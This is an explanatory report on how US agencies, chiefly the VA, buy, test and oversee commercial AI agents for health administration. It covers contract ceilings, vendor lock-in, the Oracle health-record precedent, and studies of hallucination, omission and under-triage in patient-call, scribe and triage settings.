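# Government use of commercial AI agents: buying, testing and overseeing them, with health administration as the main case

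## What is a commercial AI agent, and what does it mean to oversee one?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) to carry out a task over several steps, by calling tools such as a record search or a booking function. Public bodies have begun to buy agents from large software companies for work that clerks and call-centre staff do now. One such body is the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces and pays their benefits. In July, Salesforce (2026), best known for software that keeps customer records, announced that the VA would use its agents for tasks including patient intake, routing cases and checking benefits.

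In its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found no universally agreed definition of an agent. GAO illustrated the difference between a chatbot and an agent with a shop, where a chatbot can tell a customer where an order is, while an agent can work with other software to process the return. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, gives a more exact description in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. It then limits its questions to systems whose actions make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which excludes ordinary chatbots and systems that only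 fetch documents. By this test, an AI system that moves an appointment or changes a claim's status is acting as an agent.

A government agency that buys a commercial AI agent usually buys an agent platform, which is vendor software that the agency's own staff use to set up, connect and run agents. One example is Salesforce's Agentforce, which retailers also use. According to Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025), the customer decides which topics an agent may deal with, which instructions it follows and which actions it may take on each topic, and when it must pass a conversation to a person. Two agencies with the same licence can therefore have very different agents.

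### One request, step by step

Suppose a veteran phones a clinic to move a Tuesday appointment, and an AI agent takes the call. Companies already sell the parts of such an agent. Salesforce's *Health Cloud Developer Guide* lists ready-made actions such as Get Slots and Update Appointment. Artera, which sells software for communicating with patients, describes how its own agent handles a similar request. The agent greets the patient, asks what they need, checks their identity, searches the health record, reads back the details and then makes the change.

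The software runs a loop. It sends the model the conversation so far, the agency's instructions and a description of each available tool. The model returns text. If that text calls for a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. Developers can also make some actions run regardless of the model's output. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* distinguishes actions that run every time from actions that the model may run or skip, depending on the context. If a required input is missing, the model may try to fill it in. Whoever sets up the agent therefore chooses whether the identity check always runs or runs only when the model's output calls for it.

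| What the agent does | What could be wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the request | It takes down the wrong date, or passes over a remark about chest pain | The veteran, if the agent repeats the request back |
| Confirms identity and looks up the record | It opens the record of another patient with the same name, or accepts an impostor | The veteran, if the details sound wrong; an impostor will not complain |
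| Checks open slots | It searches the wrong clinic, or offers a visit too short for the purpose | A scheduler who knows the clinic |
| Books a slot | It cancels the old appointment and fails to make the new one, or picks a date later than the doctor wanted | Clinic staff, if the change appears in a list that they read |
| Writes a note | It records that the patient declined care, when the patient asked for another day | The next clinician to open the record, perhaps weeks later |
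| Sends a message | The message goes to an old number, or gives a time that differs from the booking | The veteran, if the message arrives |

In half of these rows, the veteran is the person most likely to catch a mistake, but can check only what the agent reports. A message confirming an appointment at 10 a.m. on Thursday looks the same whether or not the appointment is in the booking system.

The second row affects whose identity the agent acts under. An agent that serves employees acts under the identity of the employee who typed the request, but one that serves the public acts under its own identity, as Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* explains. The agent's permissions may cover a great many patients, so something else has to limit callers to their own records. Salesforce requires developers to verify the customer, store the verified identity where the caller cannot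 edit it, and restrict every search and change to that identity. If a developer gets this wrong, the agent can disclose or alter a stranger's record even though every component works as written.

### Looking up, recommending, acting

Software that retrieves information might find a veteran's next appointment and display it. Software that recommends might offer a clerk three open slots and leave the clerk to book one. Software that acts books the slot itself, so an error puts a wrong entry in the clinic's calendar instead of just showing wrong information on a screen.

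Whether an AI assistant can change records often depends on a setting rather than on which product the buyer chose. Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker* describes a switch beside each source of data in Agentforce Coworker, an assistant for a customer's employees. Employees can create or change records through the assistant only when the switch is on, and the software checks an employee's permissions only after the employee confirms the action.

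Developers can choose whether an agent asks for confirmation before it acts. Salesforce tells them that an agent should always ask before it changes data or sends an email on someone's behalf, but in Salesforce's reference for agent scripts the relevant property is an optional true-or-false value. When an agent serves the public, the customer is the one who confirms. A veteran who accepts a Thursday appointment has agreed to the time, but no VA employee has reviewed the booking.

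*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including Agentforce, using public information and letters to their developers. It describes an agent's autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be, from least to most agent autonomy, an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A single product can span several of these levels. On business platforms, people typically build the agent by hand, with close control, and the finished agent then runs with much less. In six of the products, not including Agentforce, an event such as an incoming email could start a whole task that ran without human involvement. An overseer therefore can't learn much about an agent's current autonomy from the name of the licensed product, and an administrator can change that autonomy without buying anything.

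### The chain of parties

Several companies stand between the VA and the model that handles the veteran's call. The first is a reseller. HigherGov, which compiles federal contract data, lists the VA's order as going to V3Gate through a purchasing arrangement that NASA runs for the whole government. Carahsoft, a distributor, names V3Gate as its partner on the VA's earlier Salesforce licence. Resellers handle orders and licences, and neither listing shows V3Gate helping to run the agents, so the company that holds the VA's order probably cannot see or change what an agent does on a call.

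The platform vendor can change the model behind an agent. Salesforce's *Supported Models* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and the default for Agentforce is a mix that Salesforce manages. When a supplier retires a model, Salesforce reroutes requests to a replacement. For example, the page gives Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind one Agentforce option, but also lists it among the models whose requests now go to Sonnet 4.6. Salesforce advises customers to test each part of an application with the new model. An agency that misses the notice of a change may end up running its scheduling agent on a model it has never tested.

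The model supplier, the company whose language model the agent uses, may see very little customer data. In some arrangements the data goes straight to OpenAI. In others it goes to a hosting company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and the model's developer receives none of it. Salesforce says its agreements prohibit outside models from retaining customer data in either case. This protects patients' privacy, but it also means the supplier cannot be expected to reconstruct what its model received during a disputed call. The supplier can, however, alter or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

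The agency controls the topics, tools, permissions and settings. It can see its own records and any logs it has switched on, but it cannot look inside the model. A customer has to ask its Salesforce account executive to find out which outside model its agents use. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent on such platforms as a joint product in which neither the platform company nor the customer fully controls, or can see, the other's contribution. Salesforce's privacy FAQ nonetheless says in passing that the customer "assumes all responsibility for Agent output". This shows the vendor's starting position, but an FAQ is not a contract, and the VA's terms may differ.

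The person served has the least information. The veteran hears a voice or reads a text and can correct it, ask for a human or complain afterwards, but may not know that the voice is software. In the index, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing this by default, and business platforms generally leave that duty to the customer deploying the agent.

### Why "administrative" does not mean harmless

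Health administration is the non-clinical work around care: answering calls, intake, routing, scheduling, checking eligibility, processing claims and approving coverage. This work determines whether and when patients reach someone who can diagnose or prescribe.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes a death in Ohio that shows how this goes wrong, even with ordinary software and no AI. A patient with a history of suicide attempts returned to VA care in Columbus in spring 2022, saw a psychologist, and missed the next appointment. VA rules required staff to make three phone calls on separate days and send a letter. Staff called twice on the day of the missed appointment and mailed the letter. The new record system showed the appointment as a no-show but failed to send it to the schedulers' work queue, so nothing prompted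 them to keep trying.

The patient died of an accidental inhalant overdose on day 56. On day 64 an administrative officer reported that missed and cancelled appointments were not reaching the queue. Oracle Health, the system's maker, recorded the fault as resolved on day 135. The facility did not record the death until the next day, after hearing from a funeral home. The investigators concluded that the lack of contact may have contributed to the patient's withdrawal from treatment, relapse and death. They also criticised a nurse practitioner's assessment, so the software was not the only problem.

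Fifty days passed between the missed appointment and the first report of the fault. The error was a missing entry, which a scheduler cannot see by looking at the queue. An agent that books, cancels and files notes could cause the same kind of error.

### Assurance, oversight and audit

These words often appear as if they were interchangeable. For the rescheduling agent they mean different work, by different people, at different times.

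Assurance is evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Before launch, VA staff might test the agent with calls involving two patients who share a name, a clinic with no free slots, or a caller who mentions suicidal thoughts halfway through, and then check what the booking system actually contains. Good results would support using the agent to move routine follow-up visits, but they would be weak evidence that it could safely handle chemotherapy sessions. They would also be less reliable if the underlying model changed. A document about the model alone is a poor substitute for testing the agent, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and on how much it may do without being asked. Staufer and colleagues warn buyers of "false assurance" for this reason. They found agent-specific safety documents for only four of the 30 products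 they studied, and Agentforce was not one of them.

Oversight is the power and the practical ability to watch a system, correct it and stop it. Here, a clinic supervisor might be able to see the day's changes, restore the Tuesday slot before another patient takes it, and turn the agent off. On some business platforms, however, the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, and a supervisor may well hesitate to shut down a phone line over one bad booking. The VA has already had trouble with monitoring. The VA Office of Inspector General's January memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the department's health arm had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The review covered chat tools that clinicians used, which are simpler than agents.

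An audit is an examination of a system and its records by someone who did not build or run it. Months after the call, an auditor might draw a few hundred rescheduled appointments and compare what each veteran asked for with what the agent did. Salesforce tells developers not to keep their own logs of prompts and responses, and to enable the platform's session records if they need logs, so an agency that never enabled them could leave the auditor short of evidence. Audits also take time. The inspector general opened the chat-tool inquiry in October 2025, raised the alarm in the January memorandum, and published the full result, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. An audit can expose a pattern of errors, but far too late to help the veteran who lost the Tuesday appointment.

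Several US bodies divide this work between them:

- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, writes the rules that federal agencies follow when they use or buy AI.
- The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges shared purchasing contracts and houses FedRAMP, the programme for approving the security of cloud services.
- GAO examines spending and programmes across the government for Congress; in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) it urged agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.
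- Inspectors general work inside individual departments but independently of their management. They can investigate, publish and recommend, but they cannot order a department to switch an agent off.

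## What have governments bought, from whom and at what price?

On 24 July 2026, Salesforce announced an agreement with the VA that has a ceiling of $1.6 billion over three years. The ceiling is the most the VA may spend, not a sum it has promised to spend. According to a footnote in the announcement, the contract lasts one year and the VA may renew it twice, for a year each time. The ceiling averages about $533 million a year. Salesforce did not give the first year's price or say whether the VA pays by employee, by conversation or on some other basis.

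Salesforce calls the deal an "Agentic Enterprise License Agreement". An enterprise licence lets a whole organisation use a vendor's products, and this one covers much more than agents. It includes Slack, a workplace messaging service; Tableau, which makes charts and dashboards; MuleSoft, which connects separate computer systems; and Data 360, which combines their data. Salesforce sold the package through its distribution network, which is consistent with the order to the reseller V3Gate described above.

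### What is running and what is promised

| Part of the agreement | Already running at the VA | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Contact centre (Agentforce Health and Agentforce Public Sector) | VA Health Connect, a round-the-clock clinical phone line on Salesforce software, with more than 40.6 million calls so far | AI agents that find information during live calls, support intake, route and triage cases, and verify benefits |
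| Slack | In use at more than 150 medical and outpatient centres | One place where staff across the department can reach colleagues, data and tasks |
| Scheduling | Unified Patient Scheduling, a VA initiative whose progress Salesforce did not describe | Help with messages to veterans, contact with care providers and coordination of the work |
| Data (MuleSoft, Data 360 and Tableau) | Not stated | A combined view of each veteran for staff and agents, and dashboards on claims and employees' performance |

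Nothing in the middle column shows an AI agent dealing with a patient. Salesforce did not say how many of the 40.6 million calls AI agents handled, if any. The two other systems it listed as already in use at the VA are ordinary software, with people doing the work. One helps suicide prevention coordinators on the Veterans Crisis Line send emergency assistance, and the other lets more than 2,100 authorised users look up whether a veteran is eligible for services. Salesforce described the agents for live calls, case routing and benefits checks in the future tense.

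The closest thing to an agent already in use is Slack-based software that Salesforce (2026) and the Veterans Health Administration, the VA's health arm, described in March. It tracks measures such as waiting times at each facility. When a measure crosses a threshold, the software opens a Slack channel and adds the medical centre's director and relevant experts, and AI summarises the background for them. The software takes a real action, but in a chat channel rather than a patient's record. The health arm was still only "exploring pilot programs" to connect Slack to the contact centre. Salesforce also said the system had saved thousands of staff hours, but didn't explain how they were counted. The health arm has more than 370,000 employees, so even 9,000 hours would average about a minute and a half per employee.

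Salesforce said in its July announcement that the VA takes an average of 28 days to arrange a visit, and that the department aims to do it in minutes "once fully deployed". The trade publication MeriTalk pointed out that the company gave no timeline. The 28 days is the time taken to arrange an appointment, not the time a veteran waits to see a doctor, so a clerk or an agent could book a visit in minutes for a date two months away. The VA's scheduling initiative mostly concerns community care, which the VA pays outside providers to deliver. If much of the 28 days is spent waiting for a private clinic to reply, faster software at the VA won't remove that delay.

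Salesforce ended the announcement by warning that the text might mention unreleased features "still in development" and advising customers to base purchases on what is already available. The same warning appears in its other government announcements, so it does not identify which of the VA's features are unfinished. But because of the warning, readers can't assume that every task listed describes a working product.

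Almost everything public about the deal comes from the seller. Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for the US military community, attributed the contract's terms to Salesforce, as MeriTalk did. Neither the announcement nor this coverage includes:

- **Test results.** There are no figures for how often the agents send a caller to the wrong place, miss an urgent symptom or misread a veteran's eligibility.
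- **Error limits.** The VA may have set an error rate at which it would pause an agent, but nobody has published one.
- **The models.** Moore (2026), in *Salesforce is expanding its Missionforce defense AI agent platform*, reported new OpenAI and Nvidia capabilities in Missionforce, the brand under which Salesforce sells to government. This does not establish which models the VA's agents use.
- **Liability.** The terms that settle who pays when an agent causes harm are not public.

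### The Army's larger ceiling

In January, Salesforce (2026) announced an Army contract with a ceiling of $5.6 billion. It runs for five years, with an option for five more, and is an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract, under which an agency places orders as it needs them, up to a maximum. Salesforce said the ceiling was "not a guaranteed purchase amount" and told investors to expect the financial effect as orders came in.

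The Army's ceiling is three and a half times the VA's, but averaged over ten years it comes to $560 million a year, only slightly more than the VA's $533 million. The rest of the Defense Department can use the Army's contract too, so the VA alone could spend almost as much per year as the whole Defense Department could under that contract. The Army signed with a wholly owned subsidiary of Salesforce, which runs the platform, while the VA's contract is with a reseller.

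The Army seems to be further along with agents. Its personnel command planned to give each of 3,000 staff an AI support agent, and to let 9.2 million soldiers, veterans and relatives use self-service tools that handle questions and cases "without human intervention". In August, Salesforce announced that the command had deployed Agentforce for those 9.2 million people. *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the Defense Department and the command had approved its agents for missions with sensitive information. These are again the vendor's accounts, and 9.2 million is the number of people who may use the service, not the number it has helped.

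### Introductory prices and what follows them

Agencies can also buy access to language models from the companies that make them. GSA negotiates discounts for the whole government through its OneGov programme, and some of the first prices were very low. Anthropic offered its Claude models for $1 per user, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency in a deal due to expire on 15 November.

Vendors have begun to replace those prices with charges for usage, which they measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* that OpenAI moved from a flat fee to usage-based pricing in September. Anthropic followed on 27 October. Agencies now get 40 per cent off Anthropic's usage charges, with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic,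 touting steep discounts*.

An agency pays nothing for idle accounts under this arrangement, but budgeting is harder. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner, which found that vendors do little to show how they calculate token use. Another firm, Forrester, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. Agents could make the problem worse because each step adds another charge for the model. A confused call with six record searches can cost several times as much as a simple one, so the agency would find it hard to forecast costs from the number of calls alone.

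The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, after Anthropic made its $1 offer. On 19 October 2026, twelve days before the discount was to end, HHS gave public notice that it intended to award Anthropic a sole-source contract, meaning one without competition. Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, reported that the department wanted a limited award to keep the service going while it prepared a competition among suppliers.

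HHS argued that only Claude would do because it needed "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". This is close to circular, because a department that defines its need as more of the product it already has will find only one seller. The notice listed fairly general functions, such as chat, drafting and summarising. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She said that if switching had become too costly or troublesome, HHS had negotiated poorly despite the warnings.

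In HHS's defense, taking a tool away from a whole department for several months, then bringing it or a rival back after a competition, would also waste money. The notice announced an intention to buy, and GSA's new discount arrived eight days later, so HHS may not have to pay full price. But the department had known from the start that the $1 offer was temporary.

### The case for buying big

One attraction of large agreements is faster purchasing. Salesforce says the Army's contract will cut purchasing times "from months to days", because the Army does not have to negotiate each order from the beginning. This covers only the time to place an order, and an agency still has to set up and test what it has bought. Salesforce also reports that it finished a new call centre for the Army's personnel command four months early and more than a million dollars under budget.

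A department that buys for hundreds of thousands of employees can also ask for discounts that a single hospital could not get. OneGov's reported savings had passed $1.6 billion by August (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*). If GSA measured those savings against list prices, which large customers seldom pay, the true saving is smaller. A first-year discount can also be a poor guide to the cost over five years.

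For agents in particular, the best argument for using a single supplier may be that it makes data easier to connect. To move an appointment safely, an agent needs the patient's identity, the doctor's instructions, the clinic's calendar and perhaps the patient's eligibility. Large agencies often keep these in different systems. In the Columbus case, the record system showed a missed appointment but did not pass it to the schedulers' queue. A well-built common data layer might have prevented that, and one supplier may find it easier to build than five who blame each other when something fails. But a common layer can also spread a wrong entry to more systems, and it can become one more thing that the agency cannot easily replace.

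### Why a supplier becomes hard to leave

A very low first price makes it harder for an agency to change suppliers later. At $1 a user, the agency has little reason to compare suppliers, and employees start to build the tool into their work. They save prompts, write guides for colleagues and learn which answers to distrust. When the price rises, switching would mean months of complaints and retraining, so managers often find it easier to pay the larger bill.

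An agency can change the model behind a chatbot when it has to. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had used Anthropic's Claude in its own chatbot, Elsa. Earlier this year it began moving Elsa to Gemini after the Trump administration banned Anthropic across the government, following a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. But an agency that relies on one supplier can lose access for reasons unrelated to how well the product works.

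An agent makes an agency more dependent on its vendor. An Agentforce customer can switch to another language model and keep most of the setup work. But a customer that leaves Agentforce would have to rebuild that work on a rival platform and test it all again. Agencies are moving toward agents. *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* (Kelley, 2026) reported in June that HHS wanted to learn what it would take to offer more sophisticated AI tools across the department.

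Older software also makes the VA more dependent on Salesforce. The contact centre, the crisis line and the eligibility search all run on Salesforce, and staff discuss operational problems in Salesforce's Slack. The company advertises these discussions as a "permanent memory of best practices". They could well help a hospital director who faces a familiar problem, but the VA would have to move them or lose them if it changed supplier. A rival could still sell the VA an agent, but that agent would have to work with Salesforce's systems, and Salesforce would have little reason to make this easy.

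HHS has already met the same difficulty with ordinary Salesforce software. In May it named the distributor Carahsoft as the only company able to supply the Salesforce products and support behind one of its purchasing systems, according to a notice reproduced by G2Xchange, a site that tracks federal contracts.

### The precedent: Oracle's health record

The most expensive example here is the VA's effort to replace its electronic health record, which has been under way since 2017 and follows three failed attempts over two decades (GAO, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, 2026). In 2018 the VA signed a $10 billion contract with Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. That year an Oracle executive, Mike Sicilia, told senators that the company would cover the cost of "performance or workflow" problems above the original ceiling, according to *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion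 VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (Will, 2026).

The rollout went badly, and in 2023 the VA stopped installing the system at new sites and renegotiated the contract. Becker's Hospital Review's *VA extends Oracle Health EHR contract* explains that the VA replaced a five-year term with five one-year options so that it could review progress each year and change course. The VA also added penalties and 28 performance measures, although Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's $5 Billion Health IT Contract Adds Penalties, Oversight* noted that the department had specified only one of them, system outages.

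In August 2026 the VA raised the ceiling on its Oracle health-record contract from nearly $10 billion to nearly $27 billion and allowed orders until May 2031, although by July the system was running at only 14 of 164 medical centres (MeriTalk, 2026). The VA had looked at other suppliers that month, including Epic and Meditech. It concluded that only Oracle could meet all its requirements and that starting again would delay care, according to contract documents described in FedScoop's *$10B VA-Oracle EHRM contract will soon run out of funds and time*.

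The VA's deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, said the $27 billion for Oracle is a ceiling, not a payment, and that the department negotiates each piece of work under it, as MOAA's *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion* reported. He described a time-and-materials contract, in which the government pays for hours and supplies. But the VA's documents call the three added years "firm-fixed-price", which would normally leave Oracle to bear an overrun. Different orders may follow different rules, but an outsider cannot easily tell who bears the risk of overruns.

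*Dems demand answers on EHRM contract rise* (Will, 2026) reports further reasons from a VA spokesperson, Quinn Slaven. He said the department had told members of Congress in September 2025 to expect a total rollout cost of $37.2 billion, and that the long pause had added at least $1 billion. He said the VA had also asked for system changes and more training, and that Oracle had kept the training and help-desk work the VA once planned to take over, because this "has proven more effective". That may be true, but it also makes the VA more dependent on Oracle. Slaven told MeriTalk that the programme was "back on track", with no outages in the past 12 months.

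Oracle's executives defended the increase before Congress in November. They blamed a wider scope, delays from COVID-19, early customisation and inadequate infrastructure, and said 40 per cent of the original ceiling had been used before Oracle bought Cerner (Will, 2026, *A 'signal' to government contractors*). Sicilia, by then Oracle's co-chief executive, offered to look for savings and said the government should stop funding the programme if it saw no value in it. He also testified that Oracle's leaders had not influenced the negotiations (Oliverio, 2026, *Oracle leaders did not influence negotiations on overrun VA contract, CEO testifies*).

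At the same hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that Oracle's sales staff had pressed for commercial terms that would virtually let the company own veterans' data. Seema Verma, who runs Oracle's health business, replied that the company had "zero access" to it. Whoever is right, a supplier that an agency cannot leave is in a strong position to ask for new terms on data as well as price.

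The total cost is unsettled. In September Lawrence put it at roughly $48 billion, including upkeep. *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that by November the VA's estimate was $56.5 billion, and that federal auditors were still waiting for the records behind it.

A health record system is much harder to replace than a scheduling agent, since a hospital can go back to human schedulers but cannot treat patients safely without their records. The Salesforce ceiling is also about a seventeenth of Oracle's. But both contracts rely on one-year terms as a safeguard, which did not keep Oracle's ceiling down. The VA will probably first decide whether to renew the Salesforce agreement in mid-2027. By then it may have moved much more of its phone and scheduling work onto the platform, and the option to leave will be of little use unless the VA has kept enough staff, or another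 system, to do that work.

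## What can go wrong when agents handle patients' calls, triage and appointments?

When a patient phones a clinic, someone has to answer, record the problem, judge how urgent it is, pass it to the right team, book a visit and later check that the visit took place. An agent can fail at any of these steps, and some failures could go unnoticed for months.

Things also go wrong when staff handle calls, triage and appointments. Callers wait on hold, receptionists transfer them to the wrong department, and clinics run out of appointments. A 2025 survey cited in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) found that patients in US cities wait an average of 23.5 days for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor, 16 per cent longer than in 2009. An agent that makes some mistakes could still leave patients better off, so a buyer has to compare its errors with those of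 the staff it would replace.

### Answering the call

Several doctors' practices in South Yorkshire, in northern England, use an AI receptionist called Emma. In *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, Landymore (2026) reported complaints that Emma could not understand local accents. One patient told Healthwatch Rotherham, a local patients' watchdog, that they had hung up and not bothered trying to book.

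In such a case, the patient never gets a visit and the clinic has no missed appointment to follow up. Its phone log may show only that the system answered and the caller hung up. Unless the patient complains, the clinic may not learn of the problem until the patient becomes more ill, if it learns at all. Slurred speech can cause the same problem as an accent, and it can be a sign of a stroke, so the callers whose speech the software recognizes least well may include some who need help soonest.

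The clinics argue that Emma removes the wait on the phone because it can take many calls at once. That helps, because people also give up when they are on hold. The complaints show that some patients give up with Emma, but not whether more do so than with a busy receptionist.

Amazon now sells agents that handle incoming patient calls on their own. Kayser reported that Amazon's director of healthcare AI, citing customers, said up to 60 per cent of calls concern routine matters such as bookings, refills and opening hours. But a call that seems routine at first can turn out to be urgent. Someone who asks for an early refill may mention halfway through that they have been taking twice the prescribed dose.

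### Taking down the problem

Most of the evidence on AI-written summaries comes from scribes, programs that turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a medical note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4 on transcripts of 25 mock primary-care consultations, using 18 set-ups, and had two clinicians check each of the 450 notes. A sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support counted as a hallucination. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note counted as an omission. Either was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

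| Error | Sentences checked | Errors found | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

The percentages look small partly because they are rates per sentence. The omission rate is also a share of all the sentences in the transcripts, including greetings and small talk, so the share of relevant information lost must have been higher than 3.45 per cent. Per note, the rates were roughly one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three.

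Those averages mix good set-ups with bad ones. One of the best produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. In another, the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note. Major hallucinations rose from 4 in an earlier set-up to 25, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. An agency that writes its own instructions for an agent could therefore make the agent much worse without changing the model.

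Asgari and colleagues concluded that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, citing earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. Their best results compare well with that average, even with minor errors included. But they refined the instructions using the same 25 consultations on which they measured the results, so a fair test would need new consultations. The starting instructions also came from their own product.

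Studies that count errors in other ways find more of them. In a pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reviewers checked 356 AI-drafted notes from real visits and found accidental omissions in 18 per cent and hallucinations in 11.5 per cent. They found potentially serious omissions in 2 per cent of notes and potentially serious hallucinations in 2.5 per cent. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* compared five products on simulated visits and found that the products left out or got wrong 26 per cent of the key clinical details. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of such summaries. The lowest figure is from Asgari and colleagues.

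An omission is harder to catch in an agent's summary of a phone call than in a scribe's draft from an office visit. The doctor who reads the draft was in the room and may remember that the patient takes a blood thinner, but a nurse who reads the summary did not hear the call, and a summary without the drug looks complete. The mistake may surface when someone next reviews the patient's medicines, or when another doctor prescribes something that interacts with the blood thinner.

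AI has worked for patient intake under close supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports a trial in which AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, took histories from patients with urgent concerns at a primary-care practice. People watched the conversations live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. An unsupervised night phone line would have no one to stop an unsafe conversation.

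### Judging how soon the patient needs care

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. It can look like administration because it often ends in a booking. Suppose a patient having chemotherapy calls to postpone a visit because of a slight fever. A fever like this can signal a life-threatening infection during chemotherapy. If an agent offers an appointment next Thursday, it has in effect decided that the patient can wait until then.

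Salesforce lists "patient triage" among the tasks its software will support at the VA, in an announcement that promises to reduce "administrative burden". Triage may mean only sorting by subject when a patient asks about a bill, but it means making a medical decision when a patient calls about a symptom.

The study closest to this work, *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested language models on 2,000 real texts from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The sample excluded purely administrative messages. Three doctors read each text without seeing the AI's answer and identified 165 that described a hazard, such as a worsening mental illness or a child's overdose. The researchers told the models to put safety first and escalate when in doubt, but GPT-5.5 still caught only 53 of the 165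 hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 49 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 3.

Basu and colleagues had decided that a tool could triage without a doctor only if it caught at least 80 per cent of hazards and correctly passed at least 80 per cent of harmless messages. None of the tools or combinations they tried met this standard. One worked as a first screen, catching 86 per cent of hazards and missing 12 per 1,000 messages. But it flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages for a clinician to read, so it would have saved clinicians about a quarter of their reading.

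The models saw one message at a time and, unlike a phone agent, could not ask questions. The researchers also did not test the medical assistants and care coordinators who usually read such messages first, and who presumably miss some hazards too. But the doctors mostly agreed about which messages were hazardous, so disagreement over the right answers does not fully explain the models' failures.

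A more widely quoted result rests on weaker evidence. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 per cent), OpenAI's consumer health tool advised care within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department. But all 64 responses came from variations on four written cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The tool missed no emergencies in 128 responses to a separate set of textbook cases, including stroke and severe allergic reaction.

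Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four cases to six other models. The under-triage rate was 17 per cent when the models had to answer the original exam-style question with one of four letters, and 50 per cent when they answered a reworded version in ordinary prose. Every prose reply scored as under-triage advised the patient to get care the same day, which counted as too slow.

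The answer format could matter just as much on a working phone line. In another asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option. An agent that files calls under priority codes makes a similar forced choice, so it could tell a caller to go to hospital and still put the call in the routine queue.

Results also vary with the medical problem. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89 per cent accuracy across six models, which mostly recognised the cases that needed immediate care. But half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50 per cent. Making a model's answers more repeatable does not necessarily make them safer. When Harada (2026) did this in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, the model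 still underrated urgent symptoms.

If an agent files an urgent symptom as routine, staff may discover the mistake within hours if the patient calls again or goes to an emergency department. The mistake may also go unnoticed until the appointment. Even after a bad outcome, the hospital that treats the patient may never learn that an agent took a call about the symptom a week earlier.

### A caller in crisis

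Language models recognise most psychiatric emergencies when somebody describes them fully. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5 per cent), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. But each message contained every fact needed for the decision and typically ran to more than 500 words. A distressed caller is unlikely to give so much detail.

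Transferring the call whenever the chatbot reports low confidence would have caught none of these 23 mistakes, because the chatbots rated their confidence as high in every case.

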